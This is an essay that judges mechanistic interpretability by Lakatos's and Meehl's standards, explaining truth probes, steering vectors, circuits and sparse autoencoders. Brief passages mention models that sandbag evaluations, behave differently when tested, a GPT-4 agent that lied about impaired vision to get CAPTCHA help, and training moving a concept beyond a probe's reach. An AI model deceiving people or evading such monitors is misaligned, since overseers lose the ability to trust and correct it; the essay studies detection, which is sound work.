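# Is mechanistic interpretability a progressing research programme for AI safety?

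## What mechanistic interpretability is and why safety researchers want it

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains a trained neural network's behaviour by identifying the internal components and computations that cause it. Most current work studies large language models, the networks behind chatbots. Researchers hope these explanations will let them predict how a model will act in new situations, correct its faults and check whether it is safe to deploy. The field took its name in 2020 and has grown quickly since, partly with money from funders who worry about catastrophic risks from AI.

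Researchers disagree about whether the field is making progress towards these goals. The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed judging a line of research by whether it predicts new facts that turn out to be true. This is a demanding test for a field whose main benefits still lie in the future. To apply it, we need some idea of what the field studies and which results belong to it.

### Why a network is opaque although every number in it is readable

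Developers train a neural network instead of writing the rules it follows. The training process adjusts the network's parameters, which are billions of numbers, until the outputs are good. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers do not need to understand the resulting mechanisms and almost never do.

Yet anyone who has the model's files can read each parameter, run the model on any sentence, record every intermediate result, change one of them and run the model again. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare this position to that of a physicist who could measure and move every atom at will. They also explain why such access falls short of understanding. For any single input, the complete record of the arithmetic is a formal proof that the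 network produces its output, but this record is rarely illuminating because it is enormous and covers only that input. A good explanation is short enough for a person to grasp and lets that person predict what the network will do with inputs nobody has tried.

Even a small language model produces a large number of values when it processes text. Llama-3.1-8B, the main model studied in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026), processes text in 32 successive layers. After each layer, it holds 4,096 numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word). A ten-token sentence therefore produces about 1.3 million numbers, not counting the intermediate values inside the layers, and none of them is labelled.

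### One example: true and false sentences

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave Meta's LLaMA-2 models sentences such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada," followed by the words "This statement is:", so that the natural continuation was TRUE or FALSE. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside the model between the sentence and that last word.

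A *neuron* is a single unit inside the network, and its *activation* is the number it takes on for a given input. Researchers looked for neurons that each track one concept, first in image models, and found that one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. They now look mostly at patterns across many neurons, rather than for a single neuron whose activation is, for example, high for true sentences and low for false ones. If one treats the 4,096 numbers at some point in the text as coordinates in a 4,096-dimensional space, a pattern is a direction in that space.

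A *feature* is a property of the input, or of the model's own processing, that the network represents internally, often as such a direction. The word is also used for the representation itself. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) borrows a distinction from philosophy to separate the internal vehicle (here, the direction) from its content (the truth of the sentence). A researcher can identify the vehicle correctly but misinterpret its content. Marks and Tegmark, for example, used only simple, uncontroversial statements, and acknowledge that their evidence cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed".

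The usual tool for finding such a direction is a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to detect a chosen property. The simplest version uses only averages. Researchers record the activations at the full stop of many labelled sentences, then subtract the mean for the false sentences (μ⁻) from the mean for the true ones (μ⁺) to get the direction θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻. A new sentence with activations *h*, measured from the overall mean, counts as true if the product θ · *h* is positive. Marks and Tegmark trained probes only on comparisons of numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". In the two larger models, these probes classified statements about Spanish vocabulary with more than 95% accuracy. The wording of the sentences does not explain this. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a classifier given only the words scored 0.49 on the same transfer,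 no better than guessing, while the probes scored 0.97.

So the activations contain something beyond the wording, but it may not be truth. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain sentences like "The city of Paris is in France". In layers 4 to 10, the probes were nearly perfect on sentences of that form, but they ranked true and false sentences almost exactly backwards when the sentences contained "not". A direction that tracked whether a city and a country belong together, rather than whether the sentence is true, would produce this pattern. The problem disappears in the middle layers. A probe's success on its own test data shows that the activations contain some useful information, but not what that information is or whether the model uses it.

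To find out whether the model uses it, researchers change the activations and check whether the output changes. Marks and Tegmark ran a model on the sentence with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes it true, and saved the activations. They then ran the false version and swapped in the saved activations one position and layer at a time to see which swaps moved the answer from FALSE towards TRUE. One group of activations that influenced the answer was at the end of the statement. Marks and Tegmark used the direction θ as a *steering vector*, adding it to or subtracting it from these activations to change the model's behaviour. In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding a direction derived from sentences about cities moved the answers on false Spanish statements 85% of the way to the answers on true ones. Subtracting it on true statements moved the answers 97% of the way to those on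 false ones. A probe trained by logistic regression, a more common method, classified the Spanish statements about as well, but its direction moved the answers only 33% and 52% of the way. So two probes can classify equally well even though their directions affect the output very differently. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) describes a complementary test, which deletes the part of the activations that lies along the direction and checks whether the answer to a true statement flips from "Yes" to "No".

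None of this explains how a model arrives at the truth signal in the first place. For that one needs a *circuit*, a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, worked one out in a toy model with a single layer. They trained it on short sequences that state two facts, each a subject with an attribute (France's capital, Paris). In any one sequence either both attributes were correct or the researchers had drawn both at random. The computation runs as follows:

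1. From the subject, the model retrieves the attribute that it stored during training and adds a vector for it.
2. From the attribute in the text, it subtracts the corresponding vector. If the stored and stated attributes match, the two vectors largely cancel; if they differ, both remain. A second pair of vectors, for the subjects, behaves in the same way.
3. A normalisation step rescales the total to a fixed length. This converts a difference in length into a difference in position, which a linear probe can detect.

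If α₁ and α₂ are the strengths of the two subject terms, and β₁ and β₂ those of the two attribute terms, the squared length of their sum is smaller after a true statement by 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without the normalisation step no linear probe on the stated attribute could separate true from false in this model. They also offer a reason why training would produce the signal. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements, registering the truth of one helps to predict the next. This account explains more than a probe's accuracy score does, but it covers only a very small network, in which "true" means only "the usual attribute for this subject in the training data". The team found related patterns in full-sized models, but that is weaker evidence than a worked-out circuit.

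A real model has directions for other features besides truth. *Superposition* is the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by representing them as overlapping directions, nearly but not exactly at right angles to each other. This works as long as only a few features are active at a time. On this view, the 4,096 numbers at the end of the Chicago sentence encode its falsehood along with, perhaps, cities, North America and the style of a geography quiz, spread over the same units. That would explain why single neurons respond to unrelated things.

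Researchers try to undo the overlap with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary, with as little loss as possible. Unlike a probe, which requires someone to think of truth beforehand and label examples, a sparse autoencoder needs no labels, so it might turn up features that nobody thought to look for. Researchers name a dictionary item by inspecting the texts that activate it, and they hope to find one that is active on true statements. But Sharkey and colleagues report that more often than not the dictionary has no small set of items for the concept a researcher wants, and that its contents depend on the data used to train the autoencoder.

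### Which methods count as mechanistic

Not everyone would call all of this work mechanistic interpretability. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) distinguishes four uses of the term. The narrow technical use covers research that finds causal mechanisms linking a network's input to its output through its internal representations. The broad technical use covers any study of a model's internals. The other two uses are cultural. One covers any work by a particular community, and the other covers all interpretability research, especially on language models.

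Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" while studying image models, to distinguish the analysis of circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a classification. The community that formed around his work later moved to language models, and many of its newer members came from outside natural language processing, drawn by concern about existential risk. Researchers in that field had already spent several years using probes, analysing neurons and sometimes testing their findings with causal interventions. Some of them complained publicly that the newcomers were reinventing existing tools. The complaint matters when assessing mechanistic interpretability's record because a method that predates a research programme is weak evidence of that programme's progress.

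Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a stricter technical definition. An explanation is mechanistic, on their account, if it meets four conditions:

- **Model-level:** it concerns the network itself, rather than the larger software system that adds prompts, tools and a method for choosing words.
- **Ontic:** it refers to things that really exist in the network, and not to convenient fictions that happen to help with prediction.
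- **Causal-mechanistic:** it traces a continuous chain from cause to effect with no unexplained gaps. "Metals expand when heated" fails this condition; an account of atoms vibrating harder and moving apart passes.
- **Falsifiable:** evidence could show it to be wrong.

The definitions sort the work on true and false sentences quite differently.

| Work | Broad technical sense | Narrow technical sense | Four-condition definition |
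|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe for truth | Counts | Does not count | Does not count |
| Dictionary item active on true sentences | Counts | Counts only after a causal test | Counts only as part of a fuller explanation |
| Steering with the truth direction | Counts | Counts | Does not count alone, as it leaves steps unexplained |
| Circuit that compares stored and stated facts | Counts | Counts | Counts, for the toy model |

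Sharkey and colleagues, a group of 29 that includes many of the field's best-known researchers, count probes as part of mechanistic interpretability. But they say in their review that probes detect correlations, and that researchers should use them only to suggest hypotheses for causal tests. Williams and colleagues also prefer to use the term broadly, and they doubt that a network has one true set of parts that an explanation should match. They think the best division depends on whether one wants to control outputs, understand generalisation or detect deception. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not use the label as praise, and they expect that methods outside their definition could be useful in practice.

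The choice of definition matters most where probes do well. If a probe detects a model's false statements, that is a success for mechanistic interpretability under the broad definition. Under the narrow one it is a success for an older, simpler method, and it may even count against the field, because a probe is the natural baseline for a sparse autoencoder or a circuit, meaning the simplest method that could do the same job. If probes count as part of the field too, the field gets credit whichever method does better. The four-condition definition, by contrast, is too strict. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that requiring complete pathways from input to output would exclude most of the field's early work, which would leave little to assess. The narrow technical sense seems the most reasonable basis for a verdict, with the successes of plain probes reported separately.

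### The safety argument

Developers test a model mainly by giving it inputs and examining the outputs. These tests cover a tiny share of possible inputs, and a capable model may respond differently when an input looks like a test. Sharkey and colleagues list behaviours that these tests could miss, including deliberate underperformance on evaluations and dishonest answers that match the user's beliefs. They expect the problem to grow as models become more capable, particularly if training rewards a model for appearing to have a desirable property.

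A model that is honest in general and a model that is honest only when the input resembles a test could give identical outputs on every test a developer runs. Their internals must still differ, because the two would behave differently on other inputs. Inspecting the internals might therefore reveal a difference that the tests miss. For example, a model might output TRUE while its activations fall on the false side of the truth direction.

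Marks and Tegmark had this use in mind. They cite an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 that got a person to help it with a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots, by claiming to have impaired vision. The agent's written reasoning revealed the plan, but a safety method cannot rely on that happening. Their experiments are still far from a lie detector, because they studied whether a statement in the input is true and explicitly treated deception as a separate matter.

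How well researchers need to understand a model depends on why they are inspecting it. A correlation may be enough to raise an alarm. Sharkey and colleagues concede that it may be hard to tell a feature that merely responds to deception from a mechanism that produces it, but a method that flags both would still catch the dangerous case. Anthropic has already used a probe in this way, to estimate how often one of its models registered that it was being tested. Ruling out hidden misbehaviour is much harder, since a probe that detects nothing may only mean that the relevant computation is somewhere else. The blog Astral Codex Ten explains in a 2026 guide to the field's tools that if developers penalise a model during training whenever a probe detects some concept, and the concept still helps the model earn reward, training will tend to move the concept to a place where the probe no longer finds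 it.

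## How to tell a progressing research programme from a degenerating one

Interpretability researchers often revise an explanation after it fails. If a truth probe ranks false sentences containing "not" above true ones, they can look for a representation of truth in later layers, train the probe on more varied sentences, or conclude that the early layers represent something other than truth. Such revisions are normal in science, but people can also use them to protect a favourite idea from any evidence against it. Imre Lakatos (1922–1974), a Hungarian-born philosopher at the London School of Economics, worked out a way to tell these two kinds of revision apart.

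Lakatos began from a difficulty in the work of Karl Popper, whose department he joined in 1960. Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would refute it, and that scientists should reject it once they make such an observation. But good scientists often keep a theory despite evidence that seems to refute it. If the Earth goes round the Sun, as Copernicus proposed in 1543, the nearest stars should appear to shift slightly against the more distant ones over the year. Astronomers detected no shift until 1838, because it was too small for their instruments, and by then they had long accepted that the Earth moves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains that Lakatos wanted a standard that would let scientists keep a theory in cases like this without excusing every refusal to give one up.

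### A core that stays and a belt that changes

Lakatos judged whole research programmes instead of single theories. A *research programme* is a series of theories that share core assumptions and a plan for developing them. Its *hard core* consists of the assumptions that researchers keep when a prediction fails. In Newton's programme, these were the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. To predict what will appear in the night sky, an astronomer also needs assumptions about the masses and positions of the planets, the bending of light in the atmosphere and the workings of the telescope. Lakatos called these auxiliary hypotheses the *protective belt*, because researchers respond to a failed prediction by changing them instead of the core.

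If a core C and a belt B together imply an observation O, and O does not occur, it follows only that C and B are not both true. Members of the programme can therefore keep C and change B without contradiction. The rule that they should do so is the programme's *negative heuristic*. Its *positive heuristic* is a rough plan for developing the belt.

Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, illustrates the negative heuristic with an invented story. An astronomer finds that a planet strays from the orbit that Newton's laws imply. He keeps the laws and proposes that a small unknown planet is pulling on the first one, then calculates its orbit and looks for it with a bigger telescope. If he sees nothing, he suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust hides the planet, and sends a satellite to detect the cloud. If the satellite finds no cloud, he questions the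 theory behind its instruments. Each revision protects the laws but also commits him to a further claim about the sky that other people can check.

Newton's work shows what a positive heuristic can do. He first calculated the orbit of a single planet around a fixed Sun, treating both as points. He knew that this model was false, since his third law requires the Sun to move too. He then let both bodies circle their common centre of gravity, added more planets, replaced the points with solid balls, and only later included the pull of the planets on each other. Almost none of these steps were prompted by awkward observations, because Newton could foresee most of the faults in his early models and had a plan for removing them. Toy models in interpretability, such as the single-layer network in which Ravfogel and colleagues traced a truth circuit, are acceptable for the same reason, provided that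 researchers have a way of getting from the toy to a full-sized model.

A programme is *theoretically progressive* if each new version predicts something that the previous version did not. It is *empirically progressive* if some of these new predictions come true. Lakatos called a programme *progressive* if it is both, and *degenerating* if its revisions yield no new predictions or only ones that fail. He required every revision to add predictions, but confirmations only had to arrive "intermittently".

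Lakatos's favourite example was Halley's comet, which he described in a 1973 radio talk, transcribed as LSE's *Science and Pseudoscience*. When Newton published his theory of gravitation, many people thought comets were warnings from an angry God. A little-known theory of Kepler's held that they travel in straight lines. Newton's theory implied that some comets follow ellipses and would therefore return. Edmond Halley used observations of a short stretch of one comet's path to calculate when and where it would reappear. It returned decades later, after both men had died, and according to Lakatos it did so exactly as Halley had calculated. Neither of the other views gave a reason to expect its return.

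Lakatos contrasted Newton's programme with Marxism, whose followers had predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrialised society. After it happened in Russia instead, they offered an explanation that reconciled their theory with the facts, but Lakatos could find no surprising prediction that Marxists had ever got right.

### Which predictions count as novel

Lakatos at first counted a prediction as *novel* only if it concerned a fact that nobody yet knew, and if neither a rival programme nor conventional wisdom implied it. Halley's prediction easily meets this definition, but Einstein's explanation of Mercury's orbit does not. The point at which Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts over time in a way that Newton's theory could explain only if some further body were pulling on the planet, and astronomers found no such body. Einstein's general theory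 of relativity explained the shift without one. Most physicists counted this in Einstein's favour, but by Lakatos's definition it was not a novel prediction, because astronomers had known about the shift for decades.

Lakatos's colleague Elie Zahar proposed an amendment under which a known fact can still count as novel for a programme if no rival predicts it and the programme's founders did not devise the hard core to explain it. Mercury's orbit counts as novel for general relativity because Einstein had designed the theory to solve other problems. Lakatos accepted this change in a paper with Zahar that appeared after his death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the amendment an improvement, while conceding that it may look like a convenient patch. The amendment also makes sense because a theory built to fit a fact will fit it whether or not the theory is true, so the fit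 tells us little.

Zahar's amendment matters a great deal for interpretability, because anyone can run the model and observe most of the behaviour that researchers try to explain. An explanation of familiar behaviour can count as progress only if the researchers did not construct it from that behaviour. Suppose a team notices that early-layer probes rank negated sentences backwards, and concludes that these layers register whether a city and a country belong together. The backwards ranking cannot test this explanation, because the team used it to construct the explanation. The team could instead predict that the probe will respond to the question "Is Paris in France?" much as it does to the statement "Paris is in France", although the question is neither true nor false. The prediction is novel if it comes true and nobody with a rival explanation expected it.

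Applying the amended definition requires knowing how researchers arrived at their theory, which published papers often leave out. Lakatos's hard core is also difficult to identify. Allan (2016), in *Imre Lakatos*, points out that historians can reconstruct it only with hindsight, as Lakatos admitted, and that without clear rules they may select whatever suits their verdict. Allan suggests no remedy, but a partial one is to rely on dated statements of what researchers assumed and expected before they had the results.

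Allan also doubts that scientists protect a hard core simply by deciding to. Some Newtonians did propose changes to the law of gravitation. He thinks the law survived because its inverse-square form also applied to light, heat, electricity and magnetism, so changing it for gravity alone would have made gravity harder to understand. If he is right, we can fairly ask members of any programme what they would lose by giving up a core assumption.

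### Problems of a programme's own making

Some research programmes don't make predictions about the world. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap wanted to show how observations can partly confirm a scientific theory, which is a question of logic and mathematics. This required solving a series of smaller problems, which raised smaller ones still. He solved many of them, so the programme seemed productive to its supporters. But Lakatos thought it was moving further from its purpose and ended in technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn.

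Lakatos used the term *problem-shift* for a change in the problem a programme is trying to solve. The shift is good if the new problem is more important than the old one, and degenerating if it is less interesting. In extreme cases, researchers end up solving "no other problems but those which one has oneself created".

This verdict on Carnap was unusual, because most observers thought he had won his long debate with Popper, whose attempted refutations had all failed. Lakatos agreed that they had failed, but still judged Carnap's programme the worse of the two because of where it had led. His judgement depends on an opinion about which problems matter. A defender of Carnap could reply that urns are the simple case that researchers must master first, as Newton mastered the point-like planet. At an early stage, nobody can tell whether a simplification is useful or a dead end. That becomes clear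 later, from whether researchers return to the original problem with something new.

Safety research has the advantage of a fairly clear original problem. Someone who wants to know whether a model is deceiving its users may decide that they need a list of the model's features, that finding those features requires a sparse autoencoder, and that the autoencoder needs to reconstruct activations more accurately. Each step is reasonable. But if the autoencoders improve for years by measures that only their designers use, and nobody gets better at detecting deception, the research has drifted away from its original problem, as Carnap's work on urns did.

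### Why risky predictions count for more

Lakatos rejected attempts to calculate how probable a theory is on the evidence. Even so, a short calculation with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows why he was right to value predictions that rivals do not make. Let T be a theory, R its rival and E the result of a test. If one of the two must be true, then

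P(T given E) = P(E given T) × P(T) / [P(E given T) × P(T) + P(E given R) × P(R)].

Suppose a researcher has found a direction in a model's activations that separates true sentences from false ones. Let T be the hypothesis that the model uses this direction when it decides whether to answer TRUE, and R the hypothesis that the direction reflects something that correlates with truth but does not affect the answer. The researcher initially gives each hypothesis a probability of 0.5.

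One test is to subtract the direction from the activations and see whether the answers shift from TRUE towards FALSE. Suppose this shift has a probability of 0.8 if T is true and 0.1 if R is true. Observing it would raise the probability of T to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05), or about 0.89. Another test is to check whether the probe correctly classifies new sentences of the same kind. Suppose success again has a probability of 0.8 under T, but 0.7 under R, because anything that accompanies truth in the old sentences will probably accompany it in the new ones. Success would raise the probability of T only to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.35), or about 0.53.

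The steering test also puts the theory at greater risk. If the answers do not change, T falls to about 0.18, while a failure on the new sentences would lower it only to 0.40. Popper admired this kind of risk in the 1919 tests of Einstein's theory, in which astronomers measured whether the Sun's gravity bends starlight. In a passage quoted in *Heads I win, tails you lose*, a blog post about severe tests, he writes that the theory was incompatible with results "which everybody before Einstein would have expected".

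Weak results add up slowly. It would take sixteen independent successes of the 0.8-against-0.7 kind to match one of the 0.8-against-0.1 kind. Studies that share models, data sets and methods are not independent, so a long list of encouraging papers can be weaker evidence than it seems.

All these probabilities are invented, and in practice the figure for the rival explanation is the hardest to estimate. A third explanation that nobody has thought of would also make the calculation wrong. Interpretability researchers have an advantage here because they can measure the figure for the rival instead of guessing it. In a *null control*, they run a method on a network where there is nothing to find, such as an untrained one, and count how often it gives the same result.

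### Meehl on weak theories

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, applied Lakatos's ideas to psychology. *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable* (Meehl, 1990) describes the usual course of theories in areas such as personality research. A period of enthusiasm produces many studies with mixed results, and researchers add one hypothesis after another to rescue the theory. Eventually they lose interest, without anyone having refuted it.

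Meehl blamed this partly on the weakness of the predictions. A theory in physics typically predicts a number, so better instruments make the test harder to pass. A theory in personality research typically predicts only that one group will score higher than another, or that two measurements will be correlated, and larger samples make that easier to confirm because almost any two groups differ at least slightly. A companion paper, *Appraising and Amending Theories* (1990), calls this background of real but uninformative correlations the "crud factor". Meehl and his colleague Lykken tested every pair among 45 variables and found a statistically significant relationship in 92% of them. One was between the workshop courses boys preferred at high school and the branch of the Lutheran church they belonged to.

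A probe trained on thousands of activations probably has a similar problem, because many properties of a sentence are correlated. Predicting that the probe will do better than chance is therefore about as weak as predicting that two groups will differ.

To reward precision, Meehl proposed a score that takes into account both how much a theory ruled out and how close it came to the result. Nalborczyk, in *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science*, sets out the formula:

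score = (1 − error / range) × (1 − tolerance / range).

Here the range is the span of values that seemed plausible beforehand, the tolerance is the width of the interval the theory allows, and the error is the distance from the result to the edge of that interval. Suppose a quantity can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, a range of 2, and the measured value is 0.4. A theory that predicted only a positive value has an error of 0 and a tolerance of 1, so it scores 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. A theory that predicted a value between 0.1 and 0.3 has an error of 0.1 and a tolerance of 0.2, so it scores 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. The second theory scores higher, even though its prediction was slightly wrong, because it was much more precise.

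Meehl regarded the index as rough and tentative, and it works only for theories that predict numbers or at least intervals. *When the Numbers Do Not Add Up* (*Perspectives on Psychological Science*) identifies this in its abstract as psychology's underlying difficulty, because the field's theories are mostly verbal and can at best predict an ordering. Much of interpretability has the same problem, but its researchers can still state in advance how large an effect they expect, or which of several components will matter most.

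Meehl also argued that protecting a hard core by blaming the belt is rational only if the theory already has "money in the bank", which it earns by predicting things that would otherwise be a very strange coincidence. Lakatos was more generous to young programmes and thought that some need decades before their predictions begin to succeed. This difference matters for mechanistic interpretability because the field took its name only in 2020. Perhaps the best compromise is to let researchers continue with a young programme but give little weight to their explanations of its failures until some of its risky predictions have succeeded.

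A few risky predictions are better evidence of whether a research programme is progressing than a tally of positive and negative studies. Meehl lists ten factors that distort such a tally in psychology. About half make good theories look bad, the others mostly make bad theories look good, and nobody knows how large each factor's effect is in a given case.

### Verdicts that later evidence overturned

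The philosopher of science Paul Feyerabend, a friend of Lakatos, thought that these criteria could not guide anyone. If scientists and funders abandon every degenerating programme, they will end some that would have recovered. Lakatos would then be condemning good science, as he had accused Popper of doing. If they may instead continue for as long as they like, they can call a programme degenerating, but no run of failures is ever long enough to require them to abandon it.

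Programmes that seem to have failed sometimes recover. In 1815 the chemist William Prout proposed that the atomic weight of every pure element is a whole number. Chlorine, at about 35.5, was an obvious counterexample. Prout's followers replied that their samples were impure and spent decades improving purification methods. The chemist Jean Stas abandoned the idea as baseless in 1860. After 1910, Ernest Rutherford's school recognised that atoms of one element can differ in weight and still behave identically in chemical reactions. Chemical purification could therefore never have separated them, and chlorine's 35.5 was an average of the different weights of its atoms. Lakatos concluded that nobody had ever had a good reason to eliminate Prout's programme, despite its long periods without success.

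Lakatos's own circle also dismissed a programme too early. In 1974 Peter Urbach, encouraged by Lakatos, compared the environmentalist and hereditarian programmes for explaining why groups differ in average IQ scores, and judged the environmentalist one to be degenerating by comparison. In 1987 James Flynn reported that scores had risen massively from one generation to the next in fourteen countries. The higher-scoring groups were the children and grandchildren of the lower-scoring ones, so heredity could not explain the difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this discovery put the environmentalist programme ahead.

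Lakatos's answer to cases like these was that an appraisal covers a programme's record so far, and later events can overturn it. In the talk that the LSE transcribed, he explained that scientists can honestly stay with a degenerating programme as long as they keep its record public. But he never explained how such an appraisal should affect what people do next. Motterlini (2013) notes that Lakatos died suddenly in February 1974, before writing his planned reply to Feyerabend. In his surviving letters, he often cheerfully threatens to demolish Feyerabend's position but doesn't develop an argument against it.

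Feyerabend was right that the criteria include no rule for when to abandon a programme, but they are still useful for judging how it is doing. The Urbach case is a reason to date every verdict and to state what evidence would reverse it. Researchers sometimes set their own time limit by promising a result by a certain year. Others can then hold them to it without settling how long science in general should be allowed to take.

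### Scientific progress and safety payoff

Lakatos was interested in the growth of knowledge. Many people who fund interpretability also want safer AI systems, which his criteria do not measure. A field that promises a practical benefit therefore needs two assessments, one of whether it is adding to knowledge and one of whether it is delivering that benefit.

The account of scientific progress should list novel predictions and their outcomes. The account of safety payoff should list cases where a method helped someone find or fix a fault in a real model, or make a better decision about one. Such a case counts fully only if the best alternative method would have missed the fault or required more resources. Neither account should include benefits that researchers only expect.

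Either kind of success can occur without the other. The truth circuit that Ravfogel and colleagues traced in a toy model adds to knowledge but does not help detect when a chatbot is lying. Anthropic's probe for whether a model registered that it was being tested was useful, even though it did not explain how the model produces its answers. Lakatos similarly thought that Prout's programme in chemistry would have been worthwhile even if Prout had been entirely wrong, because it improved purification.

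The accounts also require different evidence. Meehl excluded what he called purely technological generalisations from his criticism, such as the claim that a certain response to an inkblot test predicts suicide risk. A clinician can check this claim without knowing why it holds. Similarly, a correlation that would not support a theory of how networks represent truth might still make a good alarm. Researchers would have to show that the alarm works on new cases and does better than the available alternatives.

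If people merge the accounts, they can excuse a missed safety promise by pointing to an elegant circuit, or a failed theory by pointing to a handy tool. The two accounts connect only when someone claims to have ruled out a hidden tendency to deceive. Ruling one out takes more than a reliable correlation, so the claim can go into the safety account only if the science behind it is sound.

### The rivals

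Both accounts require comparing a programme with its rivals. A prediction is novel only if rivals do not make it, and a tool is valuable only to the extent that it improves on other tools. Mechanistic interpretability has three main rivals.

| Rival | What researchers examine | What they can expect on this basis | What mechanistic interpretability would have to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural testing | The model's outputs on inputs they have chosen | The model will treat new inputs much as it treated similar ones | A correct forecast of behaviour that the tests gave no reason to expect |
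| Reading the model's written reasoning | The text in which the model works through a task before it answers | The model will act in line with the reasoning it has written | A cause of the behaviour that the written reasoning leaves out |
| Finding high-level representations without tracing mechanisms | Directions in the activations that go with a property such as truth | Activations along the direction will indicate the property, and changing them will change the output | Knowledge of the intermediate steps, good enough to predict where the direction will mislead |

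Methods for finding high-level representations are the closest competitor to mechanistic interpretability, and some experiments belong partly to both. Marks and Tegmark's steering with a truth direction counts as mechanistic in the narrow technical sense, but they found the direction without a circuit or a sparse autoencoder. Results like theirs support the view that models have meaningful internal representations, but do not show that the more elaborate methods add anything. A fair comparison would give the simple method the same labelled examples and effort as the elaborate ones.

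These rivals are mostly methods, and few of their users propose a theory of how networks work. On purely scientific questions, interpretability researchers could therefore appear to win only because no one offers a competing theory. In those cases, the main alternative to rule out is that a method would have produced the same result whatever the network was doing, which is why null controls are so important.

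It is less clear what should happen if the rivals do better. Lakatos wrote in 1968 that scientists should not eliminate a theory until they have a better one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that he applied this to programmes in very poor condition, since he seemed content for people to give up Marxism with nothing to replace it. For interpretability, the answer may differ between the two accounts. A developer deciding whether to release a model can use whichever method works best. But a scientist who wants to know how a network computes its answers would still have to look inside it, because better behavioural tests would not explain that.

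## What the field assumed, what it promised, and by when

Critics of Lakatos complain that historians can identify a programme's hard core only with hindsight. Mechanistic interpretability is an easier case, because its founders wrote down their assumptions in March 2020, before most of the field's results existed. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, offered three "speculative claims" about neural networks:

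1. **Features.** Features are the basic units of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and researchers can rigorously study and understand them.
2. **Circuits.** Weights, the parameters that set how strongly one unit affects another, connect features into circuits. Researchers can understand these too.
3. **Universality.** Similar features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks.

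Olah and colleagues modelled the list on three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Two of them survive in modern biology, but Schwann was badly wrong about how cells form. Olah and colleagues thought a strong claim was worth stating even if it might also prove wrong.

### The hard core: features and circuits

The evidence came mostly from InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Some of its neurons respond to curves, each at a particular angle. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons really detect curves. In one, they set the weights of a small network by hand, following their account of the mechanism, and it behaved much like the original. Many researchers at the time doubted that networks had such meaningful parts and thought the networks relied mainly on texture.

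Universality is not part of the hard core. Olah and colleagues wrote that its failure "wouldn't be completely fatal" to their research, unlike the failure of their claims about features and circuits. Their evidence for universality was anecdotal. They had found a couple of simple features, such as curve detectors, in several image models. If universality proved mostly false, they would study a few important models and hope that those models stopped changing every year.

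Olah (2023) explains in *Interpretability Dreams* why researchers need the claim about features. The space of possible activations grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so researchers can't explore it exhaustively and have to break it into parts that they can think about separately. Without features, they would have no way to begin. This is a good reason to keep the assumption for some time, but it isn't evidence that the assumption is true.

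Olah and colleagues also presented the claims as both empirical, describing networks, and normative, recommending a way to study them. Researchers can keep the recommendation even if results count against the description. If a network turns out to have no tidy features, they can still say that looking for features is the most useful approach. Williams and colleagues already doubt the description, so the hard core belongs to the tradition that grew up around Olah, not to everyone who studies the inside of models. Most of the field's safety promises come from the same tradition.

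That tradition also has a positive heuristic, which is to start with single features and small circuits, look for patterns that recur, and work up to larger structures. Olah explains that starting with the behaviour they care about can mislead researchers. For example, an image model has a layer that detects snouts, fur and eyes just before the layer that detects dog heads. A probe for dog heads will succeed on the earlier layer, because those parts together predict a dog head very well, and the researcher will wrongly conclude that the layer contains a dog-head detector. A circuit allows a stricter test, since anyone who understands it should be able to predict what happens when they edit its weights. However, a statement about one circuit covers very little of what a model does. The safety case therefore depends heavily on Olah and colleagues' expectation that "with sufficient effort" researchers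 could break statements about a whole model down into statements about circuits.

### The protective belt

The claim about features immediately ran into a problem. One neuron in InceptionV1 responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Such neurons make circuits hard to interpret because if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections.

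Olah and colleagues kept the claim and proposed superposition to explain the exceptions. On this account, the network still represents every feature, but some neurons respond to more than one. They had found a neuron that detected cars from wheels below windows. In the next layer, the network spread this car feature across several neurons that mainly detected dogs. The network could still separate the two features later, provided that cars and dogs rarely appeared together.

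The problem was worse in language models. Olah now works at Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, recalls in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that most neurons in the first language models the company studied were an "incoherent pastiche" of words and concepts, and that this held up progress for a while. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere then borrowed sparse autoencoders from signal processing to separate the features.

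| Hypothesis in the belt | Difficulty it dealt with | What it commits researchers to |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition | Single neurons respond to unrelated things | Separating the overlapping patterns should yield features with one meaning each |
| Linear representation | Features often don't match neurons | Strengthening or removing a direction should change behaviour in a matching way |
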